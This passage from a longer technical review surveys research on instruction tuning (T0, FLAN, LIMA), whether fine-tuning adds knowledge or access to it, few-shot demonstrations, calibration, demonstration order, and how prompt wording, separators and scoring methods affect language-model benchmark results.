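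The other explanation is that T0's prompts were more varied. FLAN's instructions were usually a single sentence, while P3 includes longer and more inventive ones, such as the request from the Quora administrator. Wei and colleagues found that more templates per dataset made almost no difference to FLAN, whereas T0 improved with more prompts. FLAN's templates may have been too alike to teach the model much, but neither team tested this by training its model on the other's prompts.

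## Whether training on prompts adds knowledge or access to it

Training on prompted tasks made T0 much better than its base model at natural language inference. One explanation is that T0 learned a skill, such as comparing two sentences closely, from its paraphrase and question-answering datasets and applied it to inference, which it had not been trained on. Another is that the base model could already compare sentences, and training only made that ability accessible through prompts such as "Can we infer that...?"

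Sanh, Webson and colleagues take no position on why prompts help. The leading hypothesis, they write, is that models learn to understand prompts as instructions, but they note that other researchers had questioned how much a prompt's meaning matters.

### Training on instructions without their meaning

If fine-tuning teaches a model to understand instructions, it should work much less well when the training instructions contain almost no information. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) tested this on more than 800 tasks with written definitions, using a 770-million-parameter T5, which is from the same family as the model T0 was built on but much smaller.

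Kung and Peng found that models trained and tested with stripped-down task definitions did almost as well as models given the full ones. One full definition tells the model to choose which of two middle sentences makes a short story implausible, and to answer 1 or 2. Kung and Peng cut it to "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that require free text, they deleted the definition.

The prompts in that experiment also contained two solved examples, which could have made up for the missing definitions. Kung and Peng avoided this problem in a separate test on T0, whose prompts have no examples. They retrained the 3-billion-parameter T0 on prompts that kept only the input and, for classification, the possible labels. It scored 60.69 overall, compared with 61.93 with the original prompts.

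Much of the early gain from fine-tuning came from learning which answers were allowed. Before fine-tuning, only 27 per cent of the small T5's answers to classification questions were valid labels, and about 13 per cent were correct. After training on one item per task, 97 per cent were valid and 43 per cent were correct, about the same as the 42.6 per cent scored by a program that picked valid labels at random. With 200 items per task, the model reached 52 per cent, so more training taught it something beyond the format.

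The full-sized T0 did worse than random guessing on the same classification questions, with 34.0 per cent correct, because over a third of its answers were not valid labels. When the researchers restricted it to valid labels, its score rose to 51.3 per cent.

However, format can't explain T0's results on its test datasets. T0's base model also always chose one of the listed options, but it scored close to chance on most of these datasets. Fine-tuning must have made the model better at choosing between the options. It may have improved the model's ability to work out the answer, or linked answers the model could already work out to words such as "yes" and "no".

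Kung and Peng's results also seem to conflict with those for FLAN, which did much worse when trained without instructions. Kung and Peng suggest that instructions help mainly by listing the possible outputs. Their stripped-down definitions kept that list, while FLAN's bare inputs presumably did not.

Models trained on a broader range of requests may rely more on what a definition says. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 varied instructions and their answers, but not on this collection of tasks. Removing the definitions lowered its score for free-text answers from 44.4 to 34.8, but lowered its classification score by only about 3 points.

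### How far a thousand examples go

Another way to separate knowledge from access is to fine-tune on so little data that the model can't learn much from it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing set of tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

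"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for this later training.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

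LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations. The model could still hold one, but it failed in 15 of 42 turns. When the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed in only 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45 to 76 per cent. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach much about the subjects people discuss, so the model probably already had most of what it needed to hold a conversation.

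LIMA's success depends partly on what the judges were measuring. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of new problems, while the GSM8K copy solved 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's own evaluation prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84 per cent of the time. This suggests that a judge can prefer a response for its pleasant chat style even when the answer is wrong.

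Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of task examples. About 100 were enough to fix most formatting errors, but errors in reasoning kept falling as they added more. Accuracy roughly followed a power law:

```
P ∝ D^(1/b)
```

*P* is accuracy, *D* is the number of examples, and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The model clearly learned more than a style. But the researchers acknowledge that it may have learned to apply its existing reasoning more effectively, so steady improvement doesn't prove that it gained a new ability.

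One experiment used 100 news events from after the end of Llama 3's training data, so the model could not have learned about them in pre-training. A model fine-tuned on multi-step questions was better than the base model at learning about these events and using them to answer further questions. Fine-tuning can therefore improve how a model handles new facts as well as facts from pre-training.

### Measuring how much information a model needs

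The dispute is hard to settle while "knowledge" and "capabilities" remain undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with the model's help:

```
C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ
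```

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all in compressed form. The model and standard software libraries don't count towards its length. If a short program achieves a high score on a task that would need a very long program without the model, most of the necessary information must already be in the model. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers tried many methods and reported the shortest programs they found.

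The base model Olmo3-32B scored below 30 per cent on GSM8K with an empty prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised this to 72.2 per cent. For Olmo3-7B, about 500 bytes raised the BLEU score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. Programs this small can't contain enough information to teach a model arithmetic or French.

The results also show why the critics found a few examples were not enough. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter base model, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4 per cent only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself at 16 bits per parameter. After the developers' post-training, the same model reached 82.8 per cent, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference.

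Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. But the best score also rose by 24 points, and easier access to the old score doesn't explain that rise. The developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training data, so some of the improvement may come from practice on similar problems.

Evidence from inside models is also mixed. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a dominant view in 2026 is that fine-tuning mainly elicits existing capabilities. *Represented but misread* (2026) followed models through the stages of post-training and found that this view held for how they represented a text, but not for the models as a whole. In some models, less of the information was available at the position where the model gives its answer, so post-training can apparently make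 knowledge harder to reach as well as easier.

### Small models with known facts

Nobody knows exactly which facts the weights of a model trained on web text contain before fine-tuning. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* by training a two-layer Transformer on artificial data about 256 subjects, each with eight types of attribute. If the subjects were landmarks, the attributes might include the country and the year of construction.

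The pre-training text resembled encyclopedia entries. Each sequence gave several attributes of one subject, with 80 filler tokens before each attribute. Patterns in the filler indicated which type of attribute came next, much as the words "is in" suggest that a country will follow.

The researchers then tested the model on bare pairs, equivalent to this prompt:

```
Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,
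```

The correct answer is "Greece", but only the examples show that the prompt is about countries. The model had learned the facts and could complete the encyclopedia entries, but its accuracy on bare pairs was close to zero.

Vasudeva and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on pairs covering only half of the subjects. The model then gave correct answers about the other half too, so the facts about those subjects must have come from pre-training. The researchers say that the model had learned "a new access mechanism", a way to infer the type of attribute from the examples. The model learned this even from sequences with a few filler tokens between subject and attribute, a different format from the test.

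A simplified version of the model shows how this can work. One attention head attends to "Canada" and "Italy" and raises the scores of all countries. Another attends to "Parthenon" and lowers the scores of everything that isn't an attribute of the Parthenon. "Greece" is the only answer whose score the first head raises and the second doesn't lower. In the researchers' mathematical analysis, fine-tuning changes what the heads attend to and teaches the model the link from some countries to all countries, but doesn't change the stored facts about each landmark.

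Fine-tuning here taught the model a skill that it lacked after pre-training, inferring the relevant attribute from examples, but it added no facts about the untrained subjects. A model can gain access to old knowledge by learning a new procedure, so the two explanations of T0's gains can both be true.

Not all base models fail in this way before fine-tuning. GPT-3 can complete a similar list of people and nationalities without it. Web text contains many lists that pair different subjects with the same kind of fact, while each artificial entry concerned a single subject, so pre-training on those entries never required the model to compare subjects.

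### Why a few fine-tuning examples can unlock many facts

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, asked how much fine-tuning such a procedure needs. Each fact has three parts, such as Albert Einstein, nationality and Germany. The prompt gives two pairs, such as Einstein with Germany and Newton with England, followed by Marie Curie. The model must identify the relation that connects the pairs and then use it to find the answer for Curie.

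They proved that, under certain conditions, the number of fine-tuning sequences needed for 99 per cent accuracy grows only polylogarithmically with the number of stored facts, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm. The table uses the square of the base-2 logarithm as an example, but the real power and constants could differ.

| Stored facts | Logarithm (rounded) | Sequences needed |
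|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 400 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 900 |

In this example, a million times as many facts require only nine times as many sequences. The sequences would mention only a tiny fraction of the facts, so fine-tuning can't be teaching the facts one by one. In the researchers' experiments, eight sequences were often enough for high accuracy.

Fine-tuning needs so few examples because the model only has to learn which positions in the prompt to attend to, and these are the same for every fact. In the proof, only 13 parameters matter. The difficult part is keeping each person matched with the right country. If the model attends equally to Einstein, Germany, Newton and England, it can't distinguish the right relation from one that links Einstein to England and Newton to Germany. Fine-tuning solves this by giving one pair more weight than the other.

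The researchers simplified the problem considerably. They built the model's store of facts by hand and kept it fixed during fine-tuning, although the same attention pattern appeared in a small test with a store learned in pre-training. They also gave the model the correct relation as a target during fine-tuning. Without that target, the one-layer model in the proof could not have exceeded one-third accuracy.

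As with T0, fine-tuning these small models on some cases improved their performance on others. But Vasudeva and colleagues held out subjects, while T0's developers held out whole kinds of task. Learning to retrieve the Parthenon's country after practising on other landmarks is a much smaller step than learning to judge inferences after practising on summaries and film reviews. T0 also had to respond to written instructions, and most of its test questions required judgement more than factual recall.

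The closest match among large models is on factual questions, where FLAN without demonstrations did about as well as its base model with them. The base model evidently had most of the facts already. No such comparison exists for T0 on natural language inference, so its gains there could reflect a new skill, better access to an existing one, or both.

### Whether demonstrations still help

T0 and FLAN were trained on existing research datasets that covered a limited set of tasks. In 2022, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, which was trained on a wide variety of instructions and on human feedback on its answers, and GPT-3.5 brought this approach to public chat systems. Afridi and colleagues describe the result as a shift from showing the model a pattern to telling the assistant what you want. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, which produced reasoning models that write out long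 chains of reasoning before they answer.

If this training already makes a model's abilities easy to reach, demonstrations should add less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models trained to follow instructions, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. It compared a plain request to reason step by step with prompts that also contained worked solutions to other math problems.

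On GSM8K, the prompt without demonstrations did best once the researchers corrected the standard scoring program. The program took the last number in a response as the answer, but the instruction told the models to put the answer in a box. Eight worked solutions had seemed to help under the original scoring mainly because they taught the models to end their responses in a format the program could read. Better examples, written by stronger models, made little difference, and replacing half of their words with "XXX" usually did little harm.

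Older and weaker models (Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and the smallest Llama 3.2 model) did gain significantly from worked solutions, even under the corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models benefited more from examples because they had not learned the necessary reasoning patterns in training.

Demonstrations can make reasoning models less accurate. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models detailed solutions to problems closely matched to each test question in *From Harm to Help*. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and three lowered it by up to 35 per cent. The models often treated the new problem as if it were the solved one and copied steps that did not apply.

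But the solutions did contain useful information. The researchers had models compare the two problems, write down which methods carried over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the old solution. This raised the score of GPT-4.1, a model without a separate reasoning stage, from 34 to 48 per cent on the same competition.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that several DeepSeek-R1 models did best on AIME 2024 with a single demonstration, and that adding more rarely helped and often hurt. The single demonstration improved the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 467 per cent over a direct prompt. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, the direct prompt must have scored below 18 per cent. The demonstration may therefore have done more to correct a poor prompt than to teach the model any mathematics.

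Base models still benefit more consistently from demonstrations. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, demonstrations barely helped instruction-trained models but raised some base models' scores by more than ten points. In *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which tested models that fill in masked text, increasing the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16 raised accuracy in all 16 combinations of model and task.

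Even for base models, the benefit of demonstrations depends on the problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that demonstrations with longer reasoning generally improved an 80-billion-parameter base model's scores on MATH-500. On harder problems, demonstrations could limit how long the model reasoned, so the developers left them out.

Most of this evidence on current models comes from mathematics, where the models have had extensive training and examples add little new information. Examples can still supply information that training did not, such as how a particular research team categorizes reports of political violence.

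## How wording, format and order change the result

GPT-3's score on the inference test RTE depended on the wording of the prompt. When Sanh, Webson and colleagues tried ten wordings, GPT-3 scored 58.8 per cent with OpenAI's own and a median of 52.96 per cent with the other nine. A program that gave the same answer to every question could have scored 52.7 per cent.

All ten tests used the same weights and sentences. Someone who had tried only one of the nine prompts would have concluded that GPT-3 could not judge inferences, but it showed a little ability with OpenAI's wording and had shown more with demonstrations.

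The T0 team measured the variation between prompts by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. If five prompts score 50, 56, 64, 70 and 82 per cent, the quartiles are 56 and 70, and the interquartile range is 14 points. A single outlier barely affects it. A narrow range can also come from a model that fails with every wording. For GPT-3's nine weak prompts, the range was only 1.28 points.

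### Biases towards particular answers

Some of this variation arises because a prompt can push a model towards one answer regardless of the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 a prompt with two labelled film reviews, one positive and one negative. With the negative review first, the model classified 88.5 per cent of new reviews correctly. Swapping the two lowered accuracy to 51.3 per cent, about the level of guessing.

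One cause is that models tend to repeat the most frequent labels in the prompt. With a single demonstration, they tend to repeat its label, so one demonstration can be worse than none. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, adding one demonstration lowered the model's accuracy from 36.0 to 25.9 per cent. The model also repeated answers on factual questions. When the prompt contained four solved questions, half of the model's answers repeated one of those four answers, although only a quarter should have.

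Labels near the end of the prompt influence the answer more than earlier ones. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative. The model also favours words that are common in its pre-training text. On DBPedia, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test contains equal numbers of each.

Often the prompt simply shifts the model's probabilities. With one prompt, the model gave many bad reviews more than a 50 per cent chance of being positive, so the usual cut-off of 50 per cent misclassified them. The model could still tell good reviews from bad ones, because it generally gave the good ones an even higher chance. A cut-off of 68 per cent would have raised accuracy to 94 per cent.

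Finding the best cut-off takes labelled examples. To estimate the bias without any, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label the same probability. With one two-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 per cent. The general formula for the correction is:

```
q = softmax(W p + b)
```

Here *p* is the list of label probabilities for the new review, and *W* and *b* are the adjustments. The researchers set *b* to zero and *W* to a diagonal matrix that divides each label's probability by its probability when the input is "N/A". The softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to one, without changing which is largest. The table applies this to an invented review, using the real figures for "N/A".

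| | "Positive" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the new review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Probability after "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Ratio | 0.89 | 1.18 |

The correction changes the answer from "Positive" to "Negative". With two labels, it is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50 to 61.8 per cent. OpenAI's researchers had used a similar division on three datasets, but they computed the denominator from a prompt containing only the cue "Answer:". Here that prompt also includes the demonstrations, so the denominator captures the bias they introduce as well.

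The next table shows the effect on the largest GPT-3 with four demonstrations. The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varied across five random sets of demonstrations.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 61.0 | 85.9 | 10.9 | 1.3 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 60.2 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
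| Inference (CB) | 45.2 | 60.7 | 19.4 | 6.7 |
| Inference (RTE) | 58.7 | 60.4 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 84.6 | 86.9 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

On news topics, calibration removed most of the variation and raised accuracy by 25 points without teaching the model anything about news. On RTE, it added less than 2 points with four demonstrations. With no demonstrations it added nothing, and GPT-3 scored 57.8 per cent before and after. A bias towards "true" or "false" therefore can't be the main reason for GPT-3's weakness on RTE, at least with the wording in this test. Calibration might have helped more with the nine prompts that scored near chance.

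### The order of the demonstrations

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put four labelled film reviews in a prompt and tried all 24 orders. Depending on the model, some orders gave an accuracy above 85 per cent and others about 50 per cent. Calibration made the largest GPT-2 much more accurate on average, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the order. Adding more labelled examples also raised accuracy, but didn't reliably reduce the variation between orders.

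A good order for one model may be a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the second largest. When the researchers ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. The larger model scored about 94 per cent on film reviews in almost any order, so its ranking reflects small differences and the low correlation is less striking. Order still mattered for the largest GPT-3 when the task was to separate opinions from factual statements. Its accuracy there averaged 71.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

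Most of the bad orders led a model to give nearly every sentence the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without labelled data. They had the model write new sentences in the style of the demonstrations, labelled those sentences using each order in turn, and preferred the orders that divided the labels most evenly. They measured evenness by entropy:

```
entropy = − Σ p(label) × log p(label)
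```

With base-2 logarithms, an even split between two labels has an entropy of 1, and a 90 to 10 split has 0.47. Choosing orders this way raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews from 66.8 to 81.8 per cent. The method suits tests where the labels are about equally common, but it could mislead where one label is rare.

*Order Matters* (2025) separates the choice of demonstrations from their order, and confirms that order has a significant effect. It also reports that universally good orders are hard to find. Order may matter less in very long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues found that models became much less sensitive to it when given hundreds of demonstrations, far more than fitted into GPT-3's context window.

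### Choosing a prompt with extra data

If wording and order matter this much, a researcher can raise a score by trying many prompts and keeping the best. Comparing prompts requires labelled examples beyond the few in the prompt. Brown and colleagues used such examples to compare phrasings and numbers of demonstrations. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) examined what happens when the researcher has only the demonstrations.

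"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on 41 kinds of fact, with sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was" and an average of 12 wordings for each kind. It used five solved examples to choose a wording. One method was cross-validation, which hides one of the five examples, puts the other four in the prompt and records the probability the model gives to the hidden answer. It repeats this for each example and selects the wording with the highest average probability.

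The wordings selected this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, which the researchers identified using many more labelled examples. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording only 21 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for a random choice, and it sometimes selected a wording far worse than the average. The researchers also tried using up to 40 examples with smaller models, but this did not clearly help. Results on RTE and two other classification tasks were similar.

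Published few-shot scores may therefore overstate what a user with only a few examples can expect. This criticism matters less when the question is what a model already knows. If a wording found by a long search also works on new questions, the model must have been able to answer them, however much data the search used. Testing on new questions is essential, though, because the wording that scores best out of many on a small test may have done so by luck.

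### Training on more prompts

The T0 team avoided this problem by reporting the median over all their prompts. They also tested whether training on more varied prompts makes a model less dependent on wording, by training versions of T0 on the same 39 datasets with different numbers of prompts. The version trained with one randomly chosen prompt per dataset did much better on the held-out tasks than the base model, T5+LM, which had no prompt training. However, the spread in results between test prompts did not consistently narrow.

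The other versions had an average of either 5.7 prompts per dataset (all the prompts for the original tasks) or 8.03 (those plus prompts that reversed the task). A second experiment used all the available prompts and increased the number of datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55. The table shows the number of test datasets on which the median rose and the interquartile range shrank.

| Change in training | Median rose | Range shrank |
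|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5.7 prompts per dataset | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.03 prompts per dataset | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| From 39 to 49 datasets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| From 49 to 55 datasets | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Training on more prompts usually raised the median and narrowed the range, while training on more datasets always raised the median but seldom narrowed it. On ANLI, some test prompts did badly no matter how many datasets the model had trained on, so the range widened as the other prompts improved. GPT-3's range on RTE, by contrast, was narrow because almost every prompt failed.

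The counts don't show how large the changes were, and the second experiment had only five test datasets, all for natural language inference.

### Instructions that describe the wrong task

A model could also be robust to wording because the wording hardly affects it. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested this with more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Each template placed text between or after the two sentences, and the model answered "yes" or "no". Many of the templates described the wrong task or no task.

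| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Proper instruction | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Related but wrong task | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Unrelated task | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Empty | None |

In most tests, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 4 to 256 examples written with one template. For GPT-3, they put 16 demonstrations in the prompt instead. Irrelevant text worked as well as a proper instruction in every model. Results for wrong instructions were mixed, and empty templates did far worse than any other kind.

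The models had examples in these tests, so they could have worked out the task without the instruction. In the zero-shot tests, which had no examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did as well with wrong instructions as with proper ones. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with each of the other kinds. Yet it scored 78 per cent on RTE when the prompt asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences are grammatical, so if it had followed the grammar instruction, it would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7 per cent.

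The answer words had a larger effect than the instructions. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small bidirectional model fine-tuned on 32 examples, by 22.2 points. T0 learned faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph started with "the", with "yes" and "no" as answers, than from a proper instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog", although a person would find the second version much easier to follow.

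Webson and Pavlick conclude that the models' success casts doubt on whether they understand instructions as people do. They considered whether the models ignored the added text, but this seems unlikely because results differed between the kinds of template. A pair of related sentences followed by "yes" or "no" may have been enough to identify the task, much as demonstrations with random labels can be. A person might also assume that the question about grammar was a mistake and answer the more sensible one. A person seems less likely to do well after a complaint about Middle English inflections, but T0++ still scored 72 per cent with that template.

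### Small changes in format

Newer models can also be sensitive to changes in formatting alone. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reports that Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character separating the demonstrations. They tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to mathematics. The gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the character.

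GPT-4o scored 78.6 per cent with "@" between the demonstrations and 33.0 per cent with a question mark, but most characters made much less difference. Its average over all the characters was 69.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of that variance. A larger model was not reliably less sensitive to the choice of character. On a test of everyday knowledge, the gap between the best and worst characters was 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 for the 70-billion version.

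None of these characters contains information about history or mathematics, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. The researchers found that better separators directed more of the models' attention to the relevant parts of the demonstrations. A line break was among the best separators. Telling the model which separator the prompt used also helped, raising the Qwen model's score by 14.2 points.

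### Whether scoring exaggerates the problem

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. It compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual method compared the probabilities of the answer options. Gemma-2's score ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge read the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Gemma-2 could apparently answer the questions with every template, but some templates led it to begin its response in a form that the probability method did not account for. The rankings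 of the four open models were also much more stable with the judge.

Automatic scoring doesn't always make results less stable. On mathematics problems, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. But the scoring method may still have affected older results, because comparing option probabilities was standard for GPT-3 and T0. This method could also account for part of the effect of separators.

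An average score can stay the same across prompts even when individual answers change. Suppose one prompt leads to correct answers on questions 1 to 80 of a test, and another on questions 11 to 90. Both score 80 out of 100, but they disagree on 20 questions. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27 per cent of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. This happened on nearly half the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

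### Explaining the sensitivity and training it away

Sadrieh found that a single wording is rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54 per cent of the variability for individual examples came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular example, and searching for one ideal prompt can't remove this part. The figure was over 70 per cent for ANLI and the word-sense test WiC.

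Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause inside models with up to 4 billion parameters. They compared prompts with the same meaning and derived an approximate limit on how much the log probability of an answer can differ between them:

```
|difference in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖distance between representations‖
```

The gradient measures how strongly the answer responds to a small change in the model's internal representation of the prompt. The distance between the representations of two equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the first layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to about 70 in the last. If it had stayed close to zero, the difference in the answer would have been close to zero too. An image classifier examined for comparison moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers.

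A high limit allows a large difference but doesn't show that one exists, so Liu and Chu also forced the two representations to match at a chosen layer, and the models became less sensitive. This supports their explanation, although matching the representations would be expected to make the answers more similar anyway. They also found that the template usually influenced the model's output scores more than the question did.

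One remedy is to fine-tune a model on several wordings of each example, as the T0 team did. Ordinary training averages the changes that the different wordings produce, but these often conflict. In Sadrieh's experiments, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions for 57 per cent of the weights. A method that Sadrieh adapted from work on merging models discards very small changes and averages only those in the majority direction. If three wordings would change one weight by +4, +3 and −2, this method gives +3.5, whereas the plain average is about +1.7.

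This nearly halved the variance for individual examples when training could change all of a model's weights, with little loss of accuracy. Simply mixing different wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy, but the model could still answer the same question differently when the wording changed. Neither this nor adding a penalty for giving different answers to equivalent prompts reliably reduced the variance.

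Users can also write more precise prompts. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions. Instructions with higher average scores tended to show less variation between versions. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary. But when the researchers rewrote coding requests with technical terms and explicit directions, variation fell by 40.7 per cent. A request to "validate function parameters" is more specific than one to "check the inputs". Some apparent sensitivity to wording may be a reasonable response to an ambiguous request. All of these results came from one model, and another model scored its answers.

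### How consistent the leading models are

The strongest models of late 2026 answer nearly all simple questions correctly, but they answer fewer of them correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in the same family differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but they test the same skill at the same difficulty.

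They ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

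The second score is bound to be lower, because small error rates add up over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, it would get all 16 right only about 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were mostly on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and half from answers that changed between identical runs, which wording can't explain.

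Wording alone does not explain even the first half, because changes within a family could alter the correct answer and some versions were evidently harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems. The researchers had also selected questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception, which the text-only experiments on GPT-3 and T0 did not involve.

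Still, most failures did not look like a missing skill, because among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one of the four questions. More reasoning also often helped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35.3 per cent of families at low reasoning effort and 67.6 per cent at its highest setting.

In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For instance, when the researchers changed the key condition in a well-known riddle, the prompt might still elicit the textbook answer, which the model knew but which was no longer correct.

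## Knowledge that prompts fail to bring out

A model may give a wrong answer just because the prompt was poor, so researchers often treat a test score as a lower bound on the knowledge the model contains. The score can overstate that knowledge if the model got some answers right by chance.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* about LAMA, a test that turns facts into sentences with a missing word. For the largest part of the test, they took up to 1,000 facts from Wikidata for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth or official language, and wrote one template per relation. Given "Dante was born in ___", a model scores a point if it ranks "Florence" above about 21,000 other words. The test suits BERT, which was pre-trained to fill in missing words.

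BERT-large filled 32.3 per cent of these blanks correctly. The right word was among its top ten choices about 60 per cent of the time and its top hundred about 80 per cent. Some of the misses were narrow. It gave "Rome" and "Florence" almost the same probability as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, but ranked the wrong one first. For "English bulldog is a subclass of", it ranked "dogs" above "dog", and the test accepted only "dog". A near miss is weak evidence of knowledge, however, because Rome and Florence are both reasonable guesses for the birthplace of anyone with an Italian name.

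### Better wordings for the same facts

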